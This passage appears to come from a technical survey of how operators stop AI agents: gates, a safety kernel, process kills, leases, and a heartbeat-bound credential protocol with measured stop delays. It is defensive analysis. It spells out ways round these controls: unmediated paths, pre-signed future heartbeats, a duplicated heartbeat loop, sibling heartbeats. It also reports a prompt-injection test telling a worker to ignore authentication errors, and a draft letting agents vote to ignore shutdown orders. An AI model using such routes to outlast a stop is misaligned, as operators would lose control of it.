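Security researchers call this assumption complete mediation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes the principle from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder and notes that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act except through the gate. "The agent" here includes the model, the harness and every program either starts. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) makes no assumption about how its agents behave, but all its formal guarantees depend on the same condition. Such a gate removes the need to trust the model if engineers have found and closed every path around it.

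A single path around the gate can defeat the stop. In the web-shop migration, suppose sub-agent C's repository tool goes through the gate, but C also has a shell and a copy of the repository key on its disk. After the stop, the gate refuses C's push through the tool, but the same push from the shell succeeds. The operator sees the refusal in the gate's log and may believe that nothing was pushed.

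Such paths are easy to overlook. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gate built into an experimental operating system. Son first claimed that the gate covered all 123 paths from the agent to the system. He withdrew the claim after he rebuilt the test, listed 59 paths and found six that reached protected resources without passing the gate. Models can also open unplanned paths by calling tools that do not exist, as Llama did in 117 of 1,000 runs in Khan's experiments. If a harness passes unknown tool names to a general-purpose handler, such calls would bypass the gate unless developers wrap the handler as well.

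If mediation relies on wrappers alone, a tool that developers forget to wrap can act without going through the gate, and nobody notices. Khan therefore used two Linux features to block routes around the gate. One gives the agent's tools a private network on which only the gate is reachable. The other refuses network connections to any address but the gate's. With either in place, an unwrapped tool produces an error the first time it tries to act, so developers can find the omission before they need the gate to stop the agent.

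These two features control only network traffic. A tool could still write to a shared folder, contact another program on the same machine or use shared memory. Khan closed these channels by further restricting the requests the process can make to the operating system. In the test, the restrictions blocked all three channels, which had worked without them. A process confined this way cannot reach the mail server even after the gate has released an email, so a program outside the confinement has to send the email.

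Without such confinement, SoundGate resembles the central kill switch that Oswal and Cadeddu describe, because it relies on the code around each tool to check for permission and comply with the result. SoundGate can enforce a stop only when the tools cannot reach the outside except through it.

### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) requires from the start that its gate, the kernel, be the only path to consequential actions. The kernel must also run as a separate process, refuse when anything goes wrong, and keep a signed log that outsiders can check. A request passes through four checkpoints, any of which can refuse it. Disabling the kernel also disables the agent, because the agent does not start if it cannot reach the kernel and must halt consequential actions if the kernel stays unreachable for longer than a set time.

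The kill switch is a setting called the autonomy ceiling, which limits what the system may do without a person. Dobrin and Chmiel tested it on a program that modifies its own components, driven by an adversary built to escape control. At the normal ceiling, the kernel allowed 296 harmless changes and refused all 704 attempts to alter safety-critical parts. After they set the ceiling to zero, it refused all 300 further changes, including 91 harmless ones. In another test, while the switch was on, it refused even a change that carried the operator's genuine authorisation.

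Refusing harmless changes too makes the stop more reliable. A filter has to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and an agent may get past it by disguising a harmful action as a harmless one. With the ceiling at zero, the kernel doesn't have to make that distinction. But it also blocks useful actions, possibly including those that would repair half-finished work. SoundGate's cancellation is just as strict but applies to a single run, so other runs can continue.

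A block that is too wide also stops legitimate work. In the smart-home service that Zhan and colleagues studied, a block on all device commands prevented every wrong lamp command, but it also blocked all ten commands that an unrelated automation agent would otherwise have carried out. The assistant kept running and gave users 33 answers based on the corrupted schedule, because its replies did not count as device commands. Stopping the faulty agent's team prevented both the wrong lamp commands and the wrong answers without affecting the automation agent, but it left users without an assistant.

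Dobrin and Chmiel also sent the kernel more than 6,000 authorisation requests, many of them with forged or reused permissions, and none got past it. They acknowledge several limits. The result covers only the kinds of attack they tried, and no outside team has yet attacked a live deployment. They assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key. They also did not confirm that the changes the kernel allowed were saved, so the experiment tested only the kernel's decisions. The escape test used a copy of one company's system, and outsiders cannot reproduce it from the published code, though they can reproduce most of the other results.

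The machine-checked proof covers only one function in the program's actual code, which decides whether a client may send a request after earlier ones have failed. The function has only twelve possible combinations of inputs, and an ordinary test also covers them all. A second proof covers a simplified model of how the checkpoints refuse when something fails. The code that checks signatures and applies policies has been tested but not proved, so the main evidence for the zero ceiling is the 300 refusals and the other tests.

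### Ending the process or cutting its network

An operator without a gate can still use cruder enforced stops. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends graduated controls outside the agent's reasoning, from slowing or pausing the agent, to isolating it, to ending it completely.

Killing the process, which is how the watcher stops a polled agent, needs no cooperation from the model or the harness. It also ends the threads that survived a cancellation in Khan's tests, because threads cannot outlive their process. It does not stop programs that have detached themselves, agents on other machines, or work that another service has already accepted. Many servers restart a program that dies, so the operator also has to turn off automatic restarts. If the agent resumes from a saved state, it may repeat an action it took just before the kill. A gate that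 has recorded the run as cancelled would refuse the repeated action.

Cutting off the network blocks the agent's connections but leaves its programs running. An agent that uses a model on a remote server can no longer get new instructions from it, but a command that has already started can go on changing or deleting local files. If the model runs on the same machine, the agent can also keep starting new commands. Some blocks apply only to new connections, so the operator must also close those that are already open. A network rule can't hold an action while someone decides whether to allow it, or distinguish a first payment from a repeated one. Khan points out that software able to do both would amount to a gate.

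The table shows how these stops apply to the web-shop migration if all five sub-agents run on one machine, use a remote model and cannot bypass the gate.

| At noon | Gate cancels the run | Operator ends all agent processes | Operator cuts the machine's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A waits for the model's reply | A carries on, but the gate refuses its actions | A ends | The reply never arrives |
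| B runs tests with eight minutes to go | Tests finish | Tests end | Tests finish if they need no network |
| C is about to push code | The gate refuses the push | No push, if the process ends first | The push fails |
| D has handed a release to the deployment service | The rollout continues | The rollout continues | The rollout continues |
| E has scheduled a database change for 12:30 | The change runs unless the scheduler also has to pass the gate | The change runs if the scheduler is on another machine | The change runs if the scheduler is on another machine |

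The stops work best together. If the operator cancels the run at the gate and then ends the processes, the gate can refuse anything a surviving or restarted program submits, and A stops spending money on model calls.

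## Credentials that lapse unless they are renewed

An operator has to get a command to the right machine to cancel a run at a gate, end a process or cut a network connection. With a lease, stopping is the default, because the lease lapses unless someone renews it. The operator stops the agent by not renewing the lease, even after losing contact with the agent and all its sub-agents.

### Leases

Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases in 1989 as a way to keep copies of files consistent. A server gave each machine that held a copy of a file a lease on that copy. Until the lease expired, the server would not change the file without the machine's approval. If the machine crashed or lost its connection, the server waited for the lease to expire and then made the change.

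The server could go ahead without hearing from the holder because it knew when the holder's permission ended. An operator who sends a stop message and gets no answer can't tell whether the agent stopped or never received the message. Once a lease expires, the operator knows that the agent no longer has permission, provided the clocks agree.

*HearthNet* (2026), a smart-home system run by several agents, uses leases for commands. If an agent crashes, restarts and sends a command under an expired lease, the root agent, which coordinates the others, rejects it. The restarted agent then has to fetch the current state of the house and request new authorisation. The root agent passes a crashed agent's unfinished task to another agent only under a new lease.

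Expiry forces an agent to stop only if the service that receives its actions checks the credential's expiry date. If the agent's harness checks its own lease instead, a faulty or altered harness can keep acting after the lease expires.

### Expiry and revocation

Many online services already issue credentials that expire. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, an authorisation server gives a program an access token, which the program sends with each request. When the token expires, the program requests another. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives typical lifetimes of 15 to 60 minutes for access tokens. Short-lived certificates, which tie a program's name to its cryptographic key, last 5 to 15 minutes.

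Revocation ends a credential before its expiry date, but the service that accepts the credential has to learn that it was revoked. It can ask the issuer about every request or regularly download a list of revoked credentials. If it can't reach the issuer, it must either refuse everyone or risk accepting a credential that the operator has revoked. With expiry, the service needs only a clock and the date in the credential, but the agent keeps its access until that date.

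The identity-management company Okta sells a "kill switch" for AI agents. As of June 2026, Okta told administrators to trigger it by manually disabling the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. Okta had no automatic trigger at that time and advised customers who needed a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and written instructions for staff.

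Suppose the sub-agents in the web-shop migration received one-hour tokens at 11:50, and the operator disables renewal at noon. The tokens remain valid until 12:50, so C's push succeeds, B can push after finishing its tests at 12:08, and E can still change the database at 12:30. To stop these actions, the operator would also have to revoke the tokens, and the repository and deployment service would have to check for revocation.

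An operator who withholds renewal should still keep the agent's record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends combining a lasting identity record with short-lived, narrow authority. The record can be registered, active, suspended or retired. A suspended agent gets no new authority, but investigators can still see who owned it and what it did.

### Who sends the renewal

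Some cryptocurrency exchanges offer trading programs a timer known as a dead man's switch. The program sends the exchange a request to cancel all its open orders after, say, 60 seconds, and each repeat of the request restarts the countdown. If the program crashes or loses its connection, the countdown runs out and the exchange cancels the orders. This can't undo trades that have already gone through.

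This timer protects the trader if the program crashes, but not if the program keeps running and makes bad trades, because the program itself resets the timer. To use the timer as a stop, the trader would need a separate process to reset it, one that the trading program cannot control. The exchange would also have to refuse new orders after the timer ran out, or the program could place its orders again.

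Heartbeats can also go from the agent to a server that monitors it, as in Temporal. In the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting what agents are doing, the server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 heartbeat intervals without a message and notifies observers. The agent keeps its permissions and may still be pushing code while disconnected. When it reports again, the server restores its status.

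Withholding renewal stops an agent only if the renewal has to come from the operator or from something the operator controls. Many systems renew credentials automatically whenever an agent requests it, so the operator still has to send one command to the renewal server, rather than one to each agent. If a person must approve each renewal, the agent stops even when nobody has noticed a problem, but it also stops if that person is asleep when the credential expires.

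The Center for a New American Security proposed operating licences for AI chips, which apply the same idea to hardware. The body that issues a licence would decide whether to renew it. If the licence lapsed, any agent running on the chip would stop, even one that had stolen other credentials, but so would every harmless program. The scheme would fail if the chip's owner could alter the licence check or the clock it relies on.

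### Check-ins in the AIGA draft

*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) proposes a renewal system for AI agents in general. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that Edward Aylward submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed it. Its stated expiry date was July 30, 2026, and the IETF lists an earlier version, *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2025), as expired and archived. The 2026 draft reports no implementation or tests.

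In Aylward's design, each agent contains a protected program, the kernel, which the model and its harness cannot modify. The kernel regularly sends a regional authority evidence that the agent's software is intact. The authority replies with a liveness token, a signed, expiring statement that the agent is currently fit to operate. Services that deal with the agent must check the token's signature and expiry. The authority can therefore stop the agent from dealing with these services by withholding the next token.

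The draft sets different intervals for five risk tiers and describes them as illustrative. The last column shows how long an agent may work without reaching the authority.

| Tier | Examples | Check-in | Work allowed offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Chatbots, filters | Every 24 hours | No limit |
| T1 | Coding assistants | Every hour | No limit |
| T2 | Trading bots, vehicles | Every 5 minutes | 1 hour, with stored approvals |
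| T3 | Critical infrastructure, artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Continuous | 5 minutes, then restricted mode |
| T4 | Weaponised systems, export-controlled AGI | Real time | None |

The offline allowances weaken the check-ins. A coding assistant that loses its connection can keep changing files on its own machine indefinitely, although outside services should refuse it once its token expires. A trading bot has to check in every five minutes but may work offline for an hour. The draft also lists an unreachable authority as one of the events that make the kernel shut an agent down, but does not explain how this fits with the allowances.

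The draft also lets T3 and T4 agents resist shutdown. If a group of agents receives a properly signed order that is abnormal under their internal policy, such as one to shut down a hospital, they vote on it. If more than 75 percent vote against it, they ignore the order, enter restricted mode and alert a board of human reviewers. In restricted mode, they may only perform operations approved in advance and communicate with the authority.

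Aylward intends the vote to protect against an authority that an attacker has taken over. But the vote makes shutdown depend on the agents' agreement in the two tiers where they could do the most harm, and agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake. The vote applies to orders that the agents receive. Nothing in the draft lets them extend a liveness token by voting, so an authority could still cut off their access to outside services by not renewing the token.

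### How heartbeat-bound credentials work

The most detailed protocol for stopping agents by letting their credentials lapse comes from Saurabh Deochake of the security company SentinelOne. His example is a coding assistant that has started 50 sub-agents with one-hour tokens. When the operator shuts the assistant down, the sub-agents keep pushing its faulty code until their tokens expire. Deochake calls these sub-agents zombie agents and the time until their tokens expire the zombie window.

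His remedy is to make each sub-agent prove at every authentication that its parent was recently alive. Each agent has three secret keys:

- An identity key, with which it signs its own proofs.
- A heartbeat key, derived from the identity key, with which it signs heartbeats for its children.
- A child derivation key, also derived from the identity key, from which it computes the identity keys of its children.

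The identity and heartbeat keys each have a public counterpart, which others use to check signatures. When a parent creates a child, the child's credential includes the child's public identity key and a binding, which is a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the parent's public heartbeat key and the child's name. If someone presents a heartbeat from another parent, the hash doesn't match.

Epochs are numbered time intervals of equal length. The current epoch is *t*/Δ, rounded down, where *t* is the time in seconds and Δ is the length of an epoch. In each epoch, the parent signs a hash of its public heartbeat key and the epoch number. It then distributes a heartbeat to its children, a message of about 168 bytes made up of the signature, the epoch number, the hash and the public key.

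When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number, the challenge. The child signs the challenge, the epoch number and the heartbeat's signature with its identity key. The fresh challenge prevents anyone from reusing an old proof. The service then makes four checks, for which it needs only its clock and a stored copy of the parent's public heartbeat key:

```
verify(proof, parent_key, challenge, now):
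    age = floor(now / interval) - proof.epoch
    if age > max_age / interval:                  return REFUSE
    if the parent's signature on the epoch fails: return REFUSE
    if credential.binding is not
       hash(parent_key, credential.id):           return REFUSE
    if the child's signature on (challenge, epoch,
       heartbeat signature) fails:                return REFUSE
    return ACCEPT
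```

Deochake recommends an interval of 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30. Suppose a parent signs a heartbeat at noon and then stops. The service accepts that heartbeat in its own epoch and the next three, so the child loses access at 12:00:40. In general, the zombie window is at most

*W* + Δ + ε,

where *W* is the maximum age and ε the error between the clocks of the parent and the service.

In the web-shop migration, if an operator ended the parent agent at noon, C's push would still go through because it falls within those 40 seconds. B would finish its tests at 12:08, and the repository would then refuse its code. With one-hour tokens, the repository would have accepted B's push.

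The parent can also tell its children to shut down in an orderly way by broadcasting a special heartbeat with the highest possible epoch number. To stop a single child, it leaves that child out when it distributes heartbeats. But a heartbeat is the same for every child, so an excluded child can use a copy from a sibling and pass all four checks. One of the protocol's distribution methods even has agents forward heartbeats to one another.

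The printed checks also don't reject a heartbeat dated in the future, although Deochake reports that his program does. A service that ran only these checks would accept the special shutdown heartbeat as fresh for as long as it kept the parent's key, so an order to stop would give a disobedient child unlimited access.

The printed checks also do not establish who issued the credential. Anyone who obtained a fresh heartbeat could make a new identity key, invent a name, compute the matching binding from public information and gain access. The protocol's OAuth version fixes this problem because the service first checks the authorisation server's signature on the token. But it also lengthens the token's lifetime to about 24 hours, since access is supposed to end when the heartbeat expires. A service that checks the token but not the heartbeat would then accept a stopped agent for up to a day.

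Deochake analyses four threats and claims that the protocol handles three of them without a network connection. The last column follows from the checks above.

| Threat | Stops offline, by his account | What the stop requires |
|---|---|---|
| The parent behaves badly and the operator shuts it down | Yes | Nobody else can sign the parent's heartbeats, and no child has a store of future ones |
| An attacker steals a child's key | Yes, once the parent stops | The attacker cannot use that key to sign heartbeats for agents further down |
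| An attacker steals the parent's heartbeat key | No | The root authority must reach every service and replace the stored public key |
| The network fails or an attacker cuts it | Yes | The service stored the parent's public key beforehand |

In the last case, healthy agents also lose access when their heartbeats don't arrive. Deochake accepts this drawback because he considers a rogue agent that keeps its access the greater danger.

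### The stopping tests

Deochake tested the protocol with agents that used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model, to read files, review code, query databases and run shell commands in a sandbox. In the main test, five workers made tool calls continuously until he killed the orchestrator, the parent agent that had started them.

With one-hour OAuth tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds recorded, and their tokens remained valid for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The limit for the settings in this test was 20 seconds.

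The workers made about four calls a second in both runs, so the heartbeats changed only how long the workers kept going. At that rate, five workers could make about 160 calls in the 40 seconds that the recommended settings allow, almost as many as in the OAuth recording. Deochake's chart of calls after the shutdown shows 175 for OAuth. It shows zero for heartbeats because it leaves out the 48 calls made before access ended.

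His headline result, a zombie window 90 times shorter than under OAuth, compares 40 seconds with the one-hour lifetime of a token that nobody revokes. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the window is 7.5 times shorter. If a service can reach the token's issuer and checks every request with it, revocation takes effect at the next request, which is faster than waiting for a heartbeat to age. The protocol's advantage is that it still works when the service can't reach the issuer. In a test of this with two-second intervals, a child that had received one heartbeat and then lost all contact was refused after eight seconds, as the formula predicts.

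In the prompt-injection test, Deochake gave a worker a hostile instruction to ignore all authentication errors and continue. With only a guardrail, a filter in the agent's own software, the worker made 20 successful calls after the shutdown. With heartbeats, the model again tried to continue, but the service refused all 10 attempts. One worker is a tiny sample, but the result doesn't depend on how often models obey such instructions, because a model can't produce the parent's signature.

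The checks added only 139 milliseconds, or 0.7 percent, to a total of about 19.6 seconds over five typical tasks. But services also have to install them, and any that don't will go on accepting ordinary credentials.

### When a middle-level agent keeps signing

Another test used 49 agents in four levels: a root, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, the other 48 agents all lost access within the 20-second limit. The slowest coordinator and the slowest worker each took 16.0 seconds, and the slowest sub-worker took 15.4. He concludes that stopping a parent stops all its descendants, whether or not they cooperate.

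The published protocol does not support that conclusion for agents below the first level. When a worker contacts a service, the service checks the heartbeat of the worker's direct parent, a coordinator, which signs that heartbeat with its own key. The coordinator can sign without having received a recent heartbeat from the root, and the verifier's four checks would not reveal that the root has stopped.

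After the root dies, a coordinator therefore loses its own access to services but can still sign heartbeats for its workers, since signing takes only a key and a clock. The workers keep their access as long as the coordinator keeps signing or, in the OAuth version, until their tokens expire. If the coordinator's code stops signing when the root's heartbeats stop, the workers lose access too, but this is a harness-polled stop, which depends on the coordinator's code being intact.

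The test results don't show how the 49 agents stopped. All three levels stopped at about the same time. If each level had stopped signing only after losing its own access, the delays would have added up, and the sub-workers would have stopped well after the coordinators. The levels would stop together if services checked the heartbeat of every ancestor, or if the test program halted all the heartbeats at once. Deochake does not say which happened. He mentions that the number of signatures to verify grows with the depth of the hierarchy, which suggests that services check the whole chain, but his verification procedure and its measured overhead cover only two signatures, the one on a single heartbeat and the child's own.

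Checking the whole chain would solve the problem, because all levels would lose access within the same 40 seconds. A sub-worker would present fresh heartbeats from its worker, its coordinator and the root, and the service would need a trustworthy record of how the three are related. Deochake measured 0.08 milliseconds for checking one heartbeat, so checking four signatures would take about a third of a millisecond.

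Protected hardware could instead hold each coordinator's key and sign only if it has received a recent heartbeat from the level above. This would need no change at the services, but the delays would add up across levels. With the recommended settings, agents three levels below the root could keep their access for two minutes. The simplest arrangement is for an operator-run service to sign every agent's heartbeats directly, so that no agent's access depends on another agent's signature.

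Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, point out that if an operator revokes an agent while one of its descendants is offline, a permission stored by that descendant may still work when a later descendant presents it. In their protocol, a central record lists every ancestor of each agent, and a gate checks the whole list before every action. Once the operator has cut off an ancestor, the gate refuses all its descendants, including those that start later. The gate needs up-to-date information to do this, so it refuses actions when it can't get any.

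Zhu and Wang write that Deochake's protocol already establishes cascading revocation under its assumptions about timing and keys. The published checks do not fully support this claim. Zhu and Wang's own protocol is also at an early stage, since their prototype accepts declared identities without verifying that a caller holds the key it claims.

### Who holds the root key

Deochake places a trusted root authority at the top of the hierarchy, but in his deployment instructions the orchestrator runs the heartbeat loop. A heartbeat then proves only that the orchestrator, or someone else with its key, is running the loop, not that the operator still approves of the work. An orchestrator with shell access could start a second copy of the loop on another machine, and the heartbeats would continue after the operator killed the first.

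To prevent this, Deochake recommends keeping the heartbeat key in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that can sign with a key without revealing it. He argues that misusing the key would then take a physical attack, or one that exploits traces such as timing or power use. But an orchestrator that is allowed to request signatures from the enclave can misuse the key without copying it, by requesting heartbeats with future epoch numbers. The protocol allows these so that agents can get through planned disconnections.

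A full day of heartbeats at 10-second intervals is 8,640 messages. At the speeds Deochake measured, signing them would take less than half a second, and they would fill about 1.5 megabytes. An orchestrator that expected to be shut down could hand them to its workers, which would keep their access until the next day. Deochake advises limiting such stores of heartbeats to a small multiple of the maximum age, but an orchestrator that applies the limit itself could ignore it. The enclave would have to enforce the limit with a clock that the orchestrator cannot change.

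The key that signs the top-level heartbeats therefore belongs in a service that the operator runs and no agent can instruct. The service should sign only for the current epoch and stop as soon as the operator withdraws approval. The orchestrator would pass these heartbeats to its workers but could not create them.

A thief who steals the identity key of a worker without children can act as that worker for as long as its parent keeps sending heartbeats. In Deochake's test, services accepted both the thief and the real worker until he stopped the parent, and refused both 13.2 seconds later. A coordinator's identity key would give the thief far more power. The protocol derives an agent's heartbeat key and its children's keys from its identity key, so the thief could compute all of these keys, impersonate every agent below the coordinator and sign the heartbeats those agents depend on. With the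 published checks, stopping the root would not end the impersonation.

Protecting only the heartbeat key in an enclave is therefore not enough, because anyone with the identity key can recompute it. The child derivation key and the identity key of every agent with children need the same protection. A thief with the root's identity key could compute every key in the hierarchy. The operator could then no longer stop the agents by going silent, and each service would have to be told separately to stop trusting the old key. Deochake excludes theft of the root's identity key from his analysis.

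## How long the expiry window should be

A service refuses a child agent whose heartbeats have stopped, whether an operator ended the parent agent or the network lost the parent's messages. The expiry window, the longest a credential works after its renewal stops, is therefore also the longest interruption a healthy agent can survive. Shortening the window stops agents sooner but also halts more of them by accident.

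### Deriving the bound

Deochake's bound on the window, *W* + Δ + ε, adds up the maximum heartbeat age, the length of an interval and the clock error. If a parent stops during interval number *e*, and *W* is a whole number of intervals, services accept its last heartbeat in that interval and the next *W*/Δ. Access therefore ends at second

Δ(*e* + 1) + *W*.

The parent stopped at some point during interval *e*, so the child keeps its access for between *W* and *W* + Δ seconds afterwards. A service whose clock is ε seconds slow cuts off access ε seconds later, so the maximum is *W* + Δ + ε seconds.

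With the recommended 10-second interval and 30-second maximum age, a parent that stops at second 100 is in interval 10. The service accepts its last heartbeat through interval 13, which ends at second 140, so its child keeps access for 40 seconds after the stop. A parent that stops at second 109 is still in interval 10, so its child also loses access at second 140, after only 31 seconds. One second of clock error raises the maximum delay from 40 seconds to 41.

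Deochake measured a window of 39.2 seconds with these settings, and 7.8 seconds with settings that allow 8. But in one stress test, a service took 8.16 seconds to refuse an agent two levels below the root, slightly over the 8-second bound. He counts this test as passed and does not explain the excess. A delay in the test program may be the cause, since a second full window would have added several seconds. In another test, 50 children took up to 9.04 seconds to lose access, but he gives no bound for that test. Operators should add a small margin to the window the formula gives.

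### Slow clocks and fast clocks

A slow clock at the service makes heartbeats look newer than they are and lengthens the window. Deochake measured a window of 70 seconds when the service's clock was 30 seconds behind. A fast clock makes heartbeats look older, so a stopped agent loses access sooner, but a healthy agent can miss fewer heartbeats before it loses access too. At the recommended settings, a healthy agent can miss one fewer heartbeat for each 10 seconds the clock is ahead, and a service whose clock is 40 seconds ahead refuses every heartbeat it receives.

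People soon notice a fast clock because it stops working agents, but a slow clock causes little trouble until someone needs to stop an agent. Deochake considers the asymmetry favourable because automatic corrections usually move a clock forward, which tends to cause false stops rather than longer access. But a clock that needs a forward correction has been running slow, so the service was accepting heartbeats for too long before the correction.

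Ordinary clock drift is small. By Deochake's figures, an uncorrected quartz clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, so it would take more than two weeks to fall 30 seconds behind, and standard network synchronisation keeps the error below a tenth of a second. The larger danger is that synchronisation fails unnoticed, or that an attacker sets the service's clock back to keep an old heartbeat valid.

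Even a small clock error can cause false refusals if the service rejects heartbeats timestamped later than its own clock, as Deochake's program does. A service whose clock is one second behind will reject each new heartbeat for one second after it is issued. A child can avoid this by keeping the previous heartbeat and presenting that one instead.

For machines without a reliable clock, Deochake proposes numbering the heartbeats. A service accepts a heartbeat only if its number is higher than the last accepted number, and by no more than a set amount, such as three. He gives the window as three intervals, or 30 seconds. But the rule as described limits how many heartbeats a stopped child can use without setting a time limit. A child could save its last heartbeat, present it a day after the stop and still gain access if the service had accepted no later one.

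### From seconds to actions

The harm an agent can do after a stop depends on how many actions fit into the window. Deochake's five workers together made 3.9 calls a second. At that rate, they could make about 14,000 calls after the stop with a one-hour token that nobody revokes, compared with about 160 in a 41-second window. A team of 50 agents, each working at the same pace, would make about 1,600 calls in 41 seconds.

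Parakhin's *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) argues that fast agents need a limit on actions instead of time. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, suggested such a limit earlier in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). In Parakhin's version, each credential allows *n* operations. When the agent has used them up, it must request a new credential, which the issuer refuses if the operator has stopped the agent. Once the operator stops it, the agent can therefore perform at most *n* more operations with its current credential, however fast it works.

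Parakhin simulated an agent that made 100 calls per time step and lost its authority at the start. It made 6,000 more calls under a 60-step lease, 500 when a revocation message took five steps to arrive, and 50 with a budget of 50 calls. These figures follow from the rules of the simulation, so they illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence about real systems. He estimates that 2 percent of operations would have to contact the issuer with a budget of 50, and 10 percent with a budget of 10.

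A budget helps less when many slow agents share the work, because each credential has its own budget. In Parakhin's simulated bank, ten agents with budgets of 60 made 32 unauthorised operations on average, compared with 30 under a lease and 15 with revocation messages. A budget without an expiry date would also let an agent save its remaining calls for weeks. Something outside the agent has to keep the count, and if several services accept the same credential, they need a network connection to share that count. A credential can have both a budget and an expiry date, and end when it reaches either one.

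Both limits apply equally to harmless and disastrous calls. Suppose that one call in a thousand does irreversible damage, and that the calls are independent. The chance of at least one such call is about 15 percent in 160 calls and almost 100 percent in 14,000. Halving the 41-second window still leaves a chance of about 8 percent. Parakhin acknowledges that a hostile agent could use its budget on the most damaging operations available. Deleting a production database may take a single call, and an agent making 3.9 calls a second makes one about every quarter of a second.

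For irreversible actions, the service should therefore check with the operator's authority immediately before each one and refuse if it gets no answer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the extra network trip acceptable in most cases. The added delay is small if such actions are rare. If five of an agent's 300 calls each need a 50-millisecond check, the run takes a quarter of a second longer. The agent cannot perform those five actions while the authority is unreachable, but it can still make the other calls.

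### How often healthy agents lose access

To estimate how often false stops would occur, Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 intervals at the recommended settings, with a fixed share of heartbeats lost at random. A child with an earlier heartbeat to rely on loses access only after four losses in a row. At 10 percent loss, the chance of four losses in a row is 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent, but the simulation produced false refusals in 0.15 percent of attempts. He reports both figures but does not explain the difference.

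A likely explanation is that some children missed their first heartbeat and had no earlier one to present. The table adds the expected number of these refusals to the chance of four losses in a row, and the result is close to the simulated rates.

| Heartbeats lost | Four losses in a row | With missed first heartbeats added | Simulated refusals | Simulated, two delivery paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
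| 1% | Under 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 5% | Under 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.00% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 0.16% | 0.40% | 0.39% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 0.81% | 1.20% | 1.24% | Not reported |

If this explanation is right, a parent can prevent most of the refusals at 10 percent loss by giving each child a heartbeat along with its credential. Sending every heartbeat over two separate paths also works well, because a child misses one only if both copies get lost. Shortening the maximum age from 30 seconds to 10 raised the simulated refusal rate at 10 percent loss to 1.11 percent.

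These results assume that losses are independent. Deochake also simulated a network in which agents forward heartbeats to one another. When each agent forwarded to three others, about 11 percent of agents had no route from the parent, and false refusals stayed at about 11 percent whatever the packet loss. With five or more recipients each, every agent had a route and the false refusals disappeared. The network had a fixed set of 100 agents, so the numbers may differ if agents join and leave.

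### When the renewal service fails

At a false refusal rate of 0.01 percent, each agent loses about 53 minutes of access a year. A single failure of the service that renews credentials can block access for longer than that, and it affects every agent at once.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes such a failure in October 2025. A fault made DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services rely on, unreachable in one region. AWS's token service, which issues temporary credentials, had errors and delays for 88 minutes that night and another 88 the next morning. If agents with a 41-second window could not renew their credentials at all for 88 minutes, they would be idle for more than 87 of them.

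The same outage shows that recovery can take longer than the original fault. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and has to renew it every few minutes. During the outage, these leases began to lapse. Customer machines that were already running were unaffected, but AWS could not start new ones on servers without a lease. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the system tried to renew the leases across the region. It had so many to process that new leases timed out before it could finish setting them up, which created more work. Engineers had to limit incoming requests and restart parts of the system, and they restored all the leases only at 5:28, three hours after the database came back.

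Heartbeats avoid part of this problem because a parent signs one message per interval for all its children, so individual renewals do not pile up. But when the heartbeats return, all the agents may resume their calls at once. Spacing out the restarts protects the services they use.

An operator can run several signing services in different places so that one failure does not halt every agent. To stop the agents, the operator must then shut down every signer, since any one left running can keep them going. Signers that run the same software may also fail together. The code behind Google's June 2025 outage had been released region by region without trouble because only a later policy change triggered the fault, according to the Google report quoted in Willison (2025). Cyber Security News reported that the outage hit more than 60 products.

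Credentials that last longer make agents less dependent on the renewal service. The table assumes that agents renew their credentials only when they expire, that expiry times are spread evenly, and that nobody revokes anything.

| Credential | Most calls after a stop, at 3.9 a second | Agents halted by a 20-minute renewal failure |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats with a 41-second bound | 160 | All |
| Five-minute token | 1,200 | All |
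| One-hour token | 14,000 | One in 3 |
| 28-hour token | 390,000 | One in 84 |

Renewing early lets agents keep running through a short renewal failure without a longer expiry window. If agents replace their one-hour tokens after 30 minutes, each has at least half an hour left when the failure begins, so a 20-minute failure halts none of them.

Microsoft chose long-lived tokens for many of its office services. Its *Continuous access evaluation* reports that the company tried shorter token lifetimes, but they harmed reliability "without eliminating risks". Clients that support its newer system receive tokens lasting up to 28 hours, and Microsoft notifies participating services when an administrator revokes a user's access. The system depends on these notices arriving, which can take up to 15 minutes, enough time for about 3,500 calls at the rate of Deochake's workers. Without the notices,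 a token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator acts, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Microsoft designed the system mainly for people, who make far fewer requests.

Some client software keeps using credentials after they expire. When AWS's code library for its cloud servers receives expired credentials, it moves their recorded expiry 10 to 15 minutes into the future and tries again later to get new ones. Services can still reject the expired credentials, because the library changes only the client's own record.

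### Heartbeats issued in advance

A parent can also protect its children against interruptions by giving them heartbeats for future intervals. In Deochake's simulation, a stock of three such heartbeats reduced false refusals from 0.15 to 0.01 percent at 10 percent loss. He says this does not weaken safety.

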